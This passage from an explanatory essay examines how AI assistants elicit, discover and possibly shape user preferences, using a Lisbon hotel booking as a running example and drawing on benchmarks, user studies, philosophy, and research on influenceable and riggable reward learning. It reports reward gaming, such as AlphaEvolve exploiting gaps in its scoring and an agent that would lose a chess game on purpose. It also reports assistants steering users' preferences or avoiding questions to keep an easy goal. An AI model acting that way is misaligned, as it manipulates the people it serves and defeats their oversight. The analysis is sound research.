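| gpt-oss-120b | 26%, 23%, 8% | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 0 |

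The counts in the table are medians. All five models typically gave no explanations, although their instructions included a summary of the three categories. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said. It also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, while GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, used all five turns and had the best average score. The instructions included a reminder that users have limited attention, which may have led some agents to stop early.

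The examples were often less useful than they could have been, because the agents described items mainly by features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers used complete catalogue descriptions instead, average scores rose from 36% to 46% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 19% to 30% for gpt-oss-120b. But a simulated user takes in and remembers every feature in a description. The catalogue lists 77 features for clothes and 102 for books, and a real shopper would not read that much about ten items. The gain shows that the agents left out useful features, but an agent helping real shoppers would have to choose which ones to add.

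The benchmark also makes questions look weaker than they may be. For clothes, a question can settle only about 6 of the 37 features relevant to a typical target. Saracay and colleagues worked out this proportion from purchase records, not from the sweater study. They treated a feature as a search feature if the customer chose it more often than its frequency in the catalogue would predict. By this rule, the author's name is a credence feature for every simulated reader, even though people can say whose books they like without an explanation.

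Giving two models a user's purchase history didn't help either. Their scores fell in all three domains. A record of stays at quiet hotels would still be good evidence about the Lisbon user, but an assistant may not use it well.

### Learning to offer possibilities

Kim and colleagues train models to help users whose goals are still vague. In DiscoverLLM, a simulated user's goals form a tree that runs from general to specific. A user may know that they want a poem with an animal in it, and realize only later that it should be a pet, and later still that it should be a cat. The training works as follows:

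1. A language model lists the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing satisfies. It then makes them gradually vaguer and arranges them in trees, with about 27 requirements for each work.
2. A simulated user who knows only a few of the vaguest requirements writes a request.
3. Two language models each write a reply. If a reply asks directly about the next requirement in a tree, or contains something that satisfies it, the user becomes aware of it. Near misses count for less, so a user who would like a cat may need to see several other animals first.
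4. A program scores each reply by how many requirements it revealed, with a deduction for length.
5. The better reply continues the conversation, and the scored replies become training examples for a smaller model.

The score for a reply is

R = n − min(0.001 × max(0, k − 250), 1)

Here n is the number of requirements the user has just discovered, and k is the reply's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). A 650-token reply that offers three story openings and helps the user discover two requirements scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A short question that the user can't answer scores 0.

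Under this rule, a question can do as well as a draft if it names the right possibility. For example, "Should it be a cat?" reveals a preference that "What kind of pet?" does not. CoPref is stricter, because no question, however specific, can settle an experience feature.

Training raised the share of requirements that simulated users discovered by about 10% relative to the best alternative. In creative writing, the score of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 39.0 to 45.2 out of 100, but the final stories still satisfied only about a third of the most specific requirements. The best version alternated between offering several options and developing one of them. Instructing a model to help users discover their goals, without training it, had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B got worse because it asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This was partly a result of the study's design,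 which prevents users from naming a requirement they haven't discovered.

A study with 75 people is therefore a more important test. Each person wrote a story, poem or essay with ordinary Qwen3-8B, the same model with instructions to explore, or the DiscoverLLM version. Kim and colleagues report that people were more satisfied with DiscoverLLM and finished sooner. On at least one measure, though, its advantage over the ordinary model was small. Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the model with instructions to explore. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

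Some participants said DiscoverLLM had "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". The praise is hard to interpret because a model could receive it either by guessing what people want or by making an appealing suggestion that they then mistake for their own idea.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether participants reversed their choices, and found clear reversals in only 4 of the 75 conversations. They take this as support for their assumption that people refine their goals without abandoning them. But people also tend to stay consistent with arbitrary choices, as in the experiments on prices for an unpleasant noise.

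### The hidden answer

Both simulations decide what the user will want before the conversation begins. In CoPref, the user's preferences change after each message according to this rule:

S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ {f : message t raises feature f in a way that suits it}

S_t is the set of features on which the user has a preference at turn t. DiscoverLLM has a similar rule for direct discoveries:

I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {i ∈ R(I_t) : message t asks about i or satisfies it}

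I_t is the set of requirements the user is aware of, and R(I_t) contains the more specific ones that they could discover next.

Under both rules, the message affects which preferences the user becomes aware of, but not what those preferences are. If a simulated shopper's target is a green V-neck sweater, they will discover a liking for V-necks even if the agent shows them only round necks. DiscoverLLM doesn't commit the user to a single item, since many stories could satisfy the same requirements, but it takes every requirement from a finished work. If the original story has a cyberpunk setting, even a good Victorian draft can't make the user want a Victorian setting.

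So these users have a complete intent, not an indeterminate one. The same is true of the simulated users that researchers use to train models to ask questions, but here the intent is hidden from the user as well as the assistant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, although CoPref also assumes a complete but hidden intent.

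The assumption makes scoring possible, because there is a right answer to compare the result with. It also means neither test can detect steering. An agent that pushed real users towards whatever it showed first might do well in both, as long as it mentioned enough features. To model users who form a preference during the conversation, researchers would have to let the preferred neckline depend on what the agent had shown, and they would then need another way to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

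### Questions that help people think

CoPref uses questions to collect answers that the user already has, but a good question can also make people think of things they would have missed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), using a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some described their views in writing. Others answered open-ended or yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, or judged examples it had invented. For the first topic, two further groups rated real articles.

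Participants then judged new cases, such as 28 situations in which somebody steals bread, and GPT-4 predicted each person's judgments from what they had written or answered. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version of the paper that open-ended questions led to better predictions than every alternative for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written descriptions for stealing bread. This measure gave higher scores to methods that learned quickly. After the full five minutes, the advantage was smaller and often not statistically significant, so questions seem to have saved time more than they improved the final predictions.

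Answering questions was no more tiring than writing a description, and usually less tiring, especially when the questions needed only a yes or no. People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

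Participants who answered questions also rated how much the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't considered. These ratings were higher for bread and email addresses than for articles, which makes sense because both topics have awkward special cases. But raising new issues didn't always improve the predictions. For bread, asking questions had no clear advantage over using a written description.

The questions may have worked partly because many were about things people already knew. GPT-4 asked participants about their hobbies and where they got their news, and used the answers to predict which articles they would like. An assistant could do the same with the Lisbon request, since a user who has no view on districts can probably say what their parents complained about on their last trip.

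Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the questions had changed people's minds. For each new case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had answered questions or written a description. This is some evidence that the questions didn't push people strongly in one direction, but it wouldn't reveal smaller pushes in different directions, which are likely when every conversation is different. Participants could also look back at their earlier answers while judging the new cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but could not verify that they did.

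Tests with other models had mixed results. Mixtral, an openly available model, did about as well as GPT-4 on articles, but its questions tended to stay on one subject. After a participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, its questions were about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, it responded with a question about how running builds resilience in an apocalypse. When GPT-4o made predictions from the original conversations, open-ended questions still did best for articles but no longer did best for email addresses, partly because GPT-4o interpreted careless answers too literally.

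### Sliders and first guesses

The assistant can also make something first and let the user adjust it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that generates many versions of a text and finds the one to three main ways in which they differ. It shows these as sliders, for example from less warm to warmer, with a sample of text for each end. Sixteen people revised drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. The sliders took less mental effort and caused less frustration than typing, and people felt about equally successful with both.

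Participants valued the suggested changes, but 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought to request them. Examples evidently help people notice options, but this doesn't show that people wanted those options beforehand. Since participants felt no more successful with the sliders, the changes may have been pleasant without being important. The suggested sliders also cover only the ways in which the model's responses already vary. If every version of a letter is polite, there will be no suggested slider for bluntness, although users can add their own.

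A first guess can serve a similar purpose in technical work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) observed 11 mathematicians who used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for solutions to a problem by repeatedly rewriting a program. An assistant turned a short description into a draft of the full experiment set-up, including how to score results. Most of the mathematicians kept their descriptions brief and expected to correct the draft. One found it "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it" than to plan everything first.

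They ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, and often did not learn what they needed to specify until the system exploited a gap in the scoring. One said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that forming a goal was part of the work rather than a step before it.

This way of working suited the mathematicians because they were experts who could recognize a wrong result, and they could run a quick test before committing to a search that might take days. The Lisbon user can look at a proposed hotel before the assistant books it, but may not recognize a bad one.

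### Effort and influence

Every method can influence what the user comes to want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) says that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". The methods differ in how they influence the user and in how much work they leave to the user.

| Method | What the user has to do | How it may steer |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Think of the relevant considerations and put them into words | Suggests that the topic matters |
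| Examples | Compare them and notice which differences matter | Limits the choice to what the assistant picked |
| Full draft | Read it and work out what is wrong | Makes many decisions at once, which users may leave in place |
| Explanation | Learn something new and apply it to their own case | Stresses some consequences and omits others |
| Stated assumption | Notice it and object if necessary | Becomes the result unless the user acts |

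Explanations are risky because people ask for them when they know too little to check them. If an assistant says that the centre of Lisbon is noisy at night, a user who has never been there will probably believe it. Examples are easier to judge, but a badly chosen pair can mislead just as much. If the quiet hotel is also newer and cheaper, choosing it reveals little about how much the user minds noise. Full drafts make this problem worse, since a user who rejects one may not know which part they dislike. Kim and colleagues also warn that people find it hard to think of alternatives once they have seen a polished result.

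Stating an assumption takes the least effort, but if the user hasn't formed a preference, their silence is weak evidence of agreement. For example, they have no reason to object to a central hotel until something makes them think about noise.

Researchers could measure steering directly by showing similar users different examples and checking whether they end up wanting different things. Neither the sweater study nor the writing study did this. Until someone does, an assistant can at least avoid the more obvious kinds of influence. For the Lisbon booking, it could show two hotels of similar price and quality, one central and one quiet, and mention that the central one has bars below the window and the quiet one is a twenty-minute tram ride from dinner. It could address cost separately by showing two rooms in the same hotel at different prices, so that the user can choose without having to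 say what comfort is worth in euros.

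## If an answer is made up on the spot, is it what the user wanted?

An answer that a user makes up on the spot is not what they wanted when they typed the request, but it can still be a real decision, and an assistant should normally follow it. Cases are difficult when a different question would have led the user to a different decision.

Suppose a Lisbon user with no view on districts says "central" when the assistant asks. The worry about such answers runs as follows:

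1. When the user made the request, they had no preference between the districts.
2. The assistant's question called for one.
3. The way the assistant asked helped to determine the answer.
4. Therefore, a booking based on the answer serves whoever wrote the question, not the user's intent.

The first step is often true. As with opinions on the fictitious law, though, a new answer may still come from something the user already cared about, such as their parents' sleep. The second step is true only of some questions, because an assistant can let the user decline to answer.

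The third step covers two kinds of influence. Telling the user that there are bars below the window affects the answer by giving them a reason, while listing "central" first may affect it without giving them one. People want a well-informed friend to influence them with reasons, so only the second kind is grounds for complaint.

Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an arbitrary order of options may change the answer without benefiting anybody. The question serves its author only if the author gains from a particular answer, as a booking site would if central hotels paid it a higher commission. Researchers can gain too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for rewording questions to suit a learning algorithm's formula partly because some formulas make the algorithm easier to run. If the person answering has no aim to express more accurately, the new wording only makes their answers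 fit the algorithm better.

The argument does support the narrower conclusion that the answer isn't evidence of what the user originally meant. Whether the assistant should act on the answer depends on what kind of answer it is.

| What the answer is | What it shows about the original request | Would another fair question have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A report of an existing intent | Which outcome the user meant | No, unless the user misunderstood |
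| A decision that creates an intent | Nothing on this point | Perhaps |
| A product of the wording | Nothing on this point | Yes |

The last two can overlap, because a user may think seriously about a choice and still lean towards the option that sounded better.

### Making up one's mind

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question that people can ask about their own minds. They answer a *theoretical* question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering an existing state of mind. They answer a *deliberative* question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. A user who is asked "Which district would you prefer?" can answer in either way, and may not notice which.

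An answer the user reaches by deliberating is legitimate, even though it doesn't report an intent they already had. Someone who wonders whether they believe it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about themselves. Moran calls this *transparency*, and calls an answer reached this way an *avowal*. An avowal has an authority that nobody else's description of the person can have, because the person is making up their mind rather than collecting evidence about it. In the same way, a user who says "quiet" after thinking about bars, trams and their mother's sleep is making a decision they have the authority to make.

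The user's answer may also contradict their past choices. If they booked central hotels for their last ten trips and now say "quiet", an assistant that can see those bookings might predict that they will regret choosing a quiet hotel. It could reasonably mention the earlier trips, but it would be wrong to book a central hotel because of this prediction. The user has made a decision, and the bookings only show what they used to choose.

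Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, objects that Moran's account runs into circularity or regress when people form beliefs by deliberating, and also seems inadequate for beliefs they form in other ways. A version of the second objection applies to hotel preferences. Few people come to dislike noise by weighing arguments. If an assistant makes someone who dislikes noise list the advantages of each district, they may talk themselves out of a preference they already had.

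### When reasons run out

Deliberation doesn't always produce an answer. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) discusses choices where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that such options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

The argument relies on a small improvement. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find neither tastier than the other. If they were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream should make it tastier than the sorbet. But you might find the pie tastier with cream than without and still not find it tastier than the sorbet. In that case, the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty.

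An assistant could use the same test to tell indifference from difficulty. If the central hotel adds a free breakfast, a user who found the two hotels equally good should now choose that hotel, while a user for whom they are on a par may still be torn. The value-of-information formula can't describe the torn user, because it gives each hotel a number. If the numbers were equal, the breakfast would make the central hotel better, and if they were unequal, one hotel would already have been better.

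Other philosophers say that choices are hard because it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang replies that it would then be rational to pick arbitrarily, so the choice would not be hard. For most people, picking a district arbitrarily probably would be rational, so few choices of district are hard in this sense. The choice between spending more on one's parents and saving the money is more likely to be hard.

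Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, argues that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can create new ones by committing themselves. After several years of an on-and-off relationship with Harry, it might be equally rational to commit to him or not. Committing may give you a new, special reason to give him a kidney if he needs one. The commitment explains why you have that reason, so it can't simply be a report of a reason you already had. A commitment also differs from a promise, which takes effect only if the other person is aware of it.

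A user who decides that this will be a restful trip may, in the same way, gain a reason to turn down a bargain in the centre. But Chang is writing about love, friendship and personal projects, and a reply to a booking assistant rarely involves that much. According to a summary of a later commentary, listed in Chang's *Selected Publications*, a hard choice is difficult because it requires putting oneself behind one option, which someone who types "quiet" to get rid of the question has not done.

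### Binding from now on

An assistant doesn't need to know whether the user has made a commitment of this kind. The user is entitled to choose the hotel, so a clear instruction is enough. But an instruction takes effect when the user gives it, and doesn't change what they meant earlier.

Suppose the assistant booked a central hotel on Monday without asking, and on Tuesday the user says they want a quiet one. If the user already wanted a quiet hotel on Monday, the assistant misread the request. If they only decided on Tuesday, the central hotel was an acceptable way to carry out a request that left the location open. Either way, the assistant should change the booking if it still can.

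The two cases do differ in what the assistant should learn from the exchange. If the user reported an existing intent, the assistant has evidence about how to read their next request and might reasonably save a note that they like quiet hotels. If the user made a decision about this trip, they may still be undecided about the next one. In that case, a company that used the conversation as training data, with "quiet" as the correct interpretation of Monday's message, would teach its model to infer an intent the user didn't have when they wrote it.

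The user's authority is also limited because they are choosing for somebody else. In the dessert example from *Hard Choices*, you have authority over what tastes better to you. The Lisbon user can decide what to book, but has no authority over what their parents will enjoy, and the parents may have had a firm preference all along. The user's answer is then both a decision about the booking and a guess about the parents, and the assistant would learn more if the user asked their parents.

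### A gain of 2.4 from a useless question

The value calculation takes the user's intent as fixed from the start, so it treats every answer as a report. In the model that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use, the assistant updates its belief about the intent, θ, as follows:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · p(answer | θ, conversation so far)

The symbol ∝ means that the assistant rescales the results to add up to 1. Each possible intent gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the answer, but the formula cannot represent an intent that the question helped to create.

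In the original Lisbon example, the assistant was 60% confident that the user wanted the central hotel. The hotel the user wanted was worth 10 and the other was worth 4, so the assistant valued the question at 2.4. It asked, because asking lowered the result's value by only 1. Now suppose both hotels are worth 10 to this user, who says "central" only because the assistant seems to need an answer. The result is worth 9, but it would have been worth 10 without the question.

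The assistant calculates that its question raised the expected value of the booking from 7.6 to 10. Nothing in the conversation would correct this mistake, because the user is happy with the hotel and may even thank the assistant for checking.

A fairly simple solution to this problem is to add "the user doesn't mind" to the assistant's list of possibilities. If r is the probability that the user has a settled preference, the question is worth 2.4r, and the assistant should ask only if r is above about 42%. Estimating r is difficult, however.

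The choice is harder if answering makes the user care. After saying "central", they may start to picture their parents strolling to dinner and would then be disappointed by the quiet hotel. Its value to them falls from 10 to 4, while the central hotel is still worth 10. Suppose that saying "quiet" would instead lower the central hotel's value to 4, and that there is a 60% chance the user will say "central". The assistant can either book the central hotel without asking, or ask and follow the answer.

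| Preferences used to judge the result | Book without asking | Ask first | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had when making the request | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Those the user would have after answering | 7.6 | 9 | +1.4 |

The second row reproduces the assistant's original estimate, a gain of 2.4 minus a cost of 1. But this estimate measures the unasked booking against a preference that the user forms only if the assistant asks. If the assistant had booked without asking, nobody would have been disappointed, so the estimated gain includes avoiding a loss that could not have occurred without the question.

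### Earlier or later preferences?

An assistant that aimed to satisfy users' final preferences would have an incentive to ask questions simply to make them keener on the result. Suppose we judge each result by the preferences the user has at the end of that conversation, which might seem fairer. Asking then has an effect of −1, as in the first row. But if answering instead makes users more enthusiastic about whatever they chose, so that the chosen hotel rises to 12 and the other stays at 10, asking leads to 11 and not asking to 10.

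*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem in general. Mathematical models of AI decisions usually score every outcome with one fixed reward function. The paper instead uses a reward function R_θ that depends on the person's state of mind θ, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and lets the AI's actions change θ. It calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. The Lisbon case is normatively ambiguous because the user would want one booking if they came to care about being central and another if they came to care about quiet.

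Neither earlier nor later preferences can always take priority. In one example, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her health worries until she was content to eat badly. Her satisfaction would be real, but the earlier Alice might be horrified.

Giving priority to the earlier preferences can be just as bad. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

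Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the person's first preferences, their last ones, and those they would have developed without the AI. They conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious standard allows an action only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. If "doing nothing" means booking without asking a question, asking the Lisbon user fails this test, because the result scores 1 lower under their original preferences. Almost any question that took an indifferent user's time would also fail.

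They also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on how the influence happened. One Lisbon user may come to care about quiet after learning about the bars, and another because the assistant called the quiet hotel "exclusive". The values could be identical in both cases, even though the first user found a reason and the second responded to a flattering word. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the preference changed as well as what it changed to.

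### Questions that let the assistant steer

An assistant can favor one answer without having bad motives. If the booking site has many good central hotels and few good quiet ones, a user who says "central" is easier to satisfy. An assistant trained to satisfy users could then learn to phrase its questions in ways that lead users to say "central".

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out conditions that would rule this out. In one example, a child is undecided between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 to a child who adopts it, while medicine is worth 1. The child can choose which parent to ask, much as an assistant can choose between two wordings of a question.

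| What the child expects from the parents | Equivalent for two wordings of a question | Name |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | The user would give the same answer to both | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to recommend either career, whatever the other says | The answers are unpredictable and may differ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | One wording gets "central" and the other gets "quiet" | Riggable |

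A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts that the learner can discover but not change. In terms of the Lisbon question:

P(R | q, y) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | q, y)

R is the standard the assistant will use to judge a booking, q is the question, y is the answer, and μ is a possible state of the world, including what the user is like. The question and answer can change the assistant's belief about μ, but R depends only on μ itself.

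The weaker condition, *unriggable*, is that the learner can't push the goal in a chosen direction on average. For a single question, this means that the sum

Σ_y p(y | q) · R_y

is the same for every q the assistant could ask, where R_y is the standard it will use after answer y. With two possible answers, the chance of "central" has to be the same for every wording.

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that the weaker condition isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

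Neither condition requires the user to have an answer ready. Suppose any fair question about districts would make a certain user think of their mother's sleep and choose "quiet". The assistant can discover this about the user, but it can't change the answer by choosing a different fair wording. So a user can decide on the spot without the wording having produced the decision.

But comparing wordings is not enough, because the assistant also decides whether to ask. If the Lisbon user starts to care only after answering, both hotels are worth 10 if the assistant doesn't ask. If it does, their average values become 7.6 for the central hotel and 6.4 for the quiet one, before subtracting any penalty for asking. Asking alone changes the standard for judging the hotels, so the process is riggable even if the question is worded neutrally.

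#### Pointless questions and avoided ones

In small computer simulations of the career example, riggable learning led to two faults that people would recognize in an assistant. In one case, the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", but it could adopt that goal only by asking her. It went out of its way to ask and scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. In the other, both parents would have said "doctor", which offered little reward. The agent avoided asking them, so its goal stayed undecided, and it took the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, but the result was worth −0.1 by the standard the parents would have given it.

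Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent adopts the goal that people would have given under some fixed alternative, such as if nobody had switched the agent on, instead of the goal they actually give it. For example, an assistant might book the hotel that the user would have picked alone on a booking site. Nothing the assistant said could then change which hotel it should book. But a user with no preference might have picked the first hotel on the page, so the method would replace the assistant's influence with the site's.

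The strict condition also conflicts with letting users change their minds. The researchers acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An assistant that met the condition by fixing its goal in advance would have to ignore some decisions the user made during the conversation, including good ones.

### Checking an answer

Offering a "no preference" option saves an indifferent user from inventing a view and stops the assistant from recording one. The user still has to read and answer the question, though, and some people choose such options to avoid thinking. The option also doesn't distinguish users who find two hotels equally good from those who are torn between them. If the assistant then books the cheaper hotel, the first group should be pleased, but the second may still have wanted help with the choice.

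Ghafouri and colleagues match different checks to different faults in people's answers. Repeating a question in a later session can reveal that a person had no view, rewording it can reveal a preference constructed on the spot, and shuffling the options can reveal that someone is picking the first acceptable one. All three checks can miss a person who consistently understands the question differently from its author. A user who takes "quiet" to mean "far from everything" might reject a quiet hotel every time they are asked, yet still want one where the parents can sleep.

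Asking twice also burdens the user. Two Lisbon questions impose a burden of 2, and even a user with a settled preference gains only 2.4 from them. Asking both is therefore worthwhile only if the assistant is at least 83% confident that the user has a preference, in which case one question would probably do. Designers can test wordings without asking anyone twice by giving each wording to a different group of users and dropping those that shift the answers. But if 60% of each group says "central", that shows only that neither wording favours "central" overall. Many individuals might still have answered the other version differently, with the changes cancelling out. In the terms used above, the test can show that the wordings are unriggable but not that they are uninfluenceable.

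Asking again before the cancellation deadline gives the user a chance to notice any regret. The assistant can rebook if the answer has changed; otherwise the booking can stand, whether or not the user had the preference before the first question.

Repeating the question can't undo the assistant's influence, though. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if the system made him believe them. If it then asked him what he wants, his answer would only reflect the change it had caused.

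The assistant can tell the user what its question left out and ask whether they stand by their answer. It might say, "I asked about noise but didn't mention that the quiet hotel is a twenty-minute tram ride from most restaurants. Do you still want it?" This gives a user who replied without much thought a chance to decide properly. A yes is a good reason to book the hotel, but it doesn't show what the original request meant.

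Endorsement can also result from the influence it is supposed to check, as when Alice ends up content with her diet. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fuller model would include people's preferences about how their own preferences change. Users sometimes express these in advance. A user who says "Help me work out what my parents would like" is inviting the assistant to influence their thinking, unlike one who says "just book somewhere sensible." The Lisbon request doesn't indicate which kind of help the user wants, and if the assistant asks, they may not know that either.
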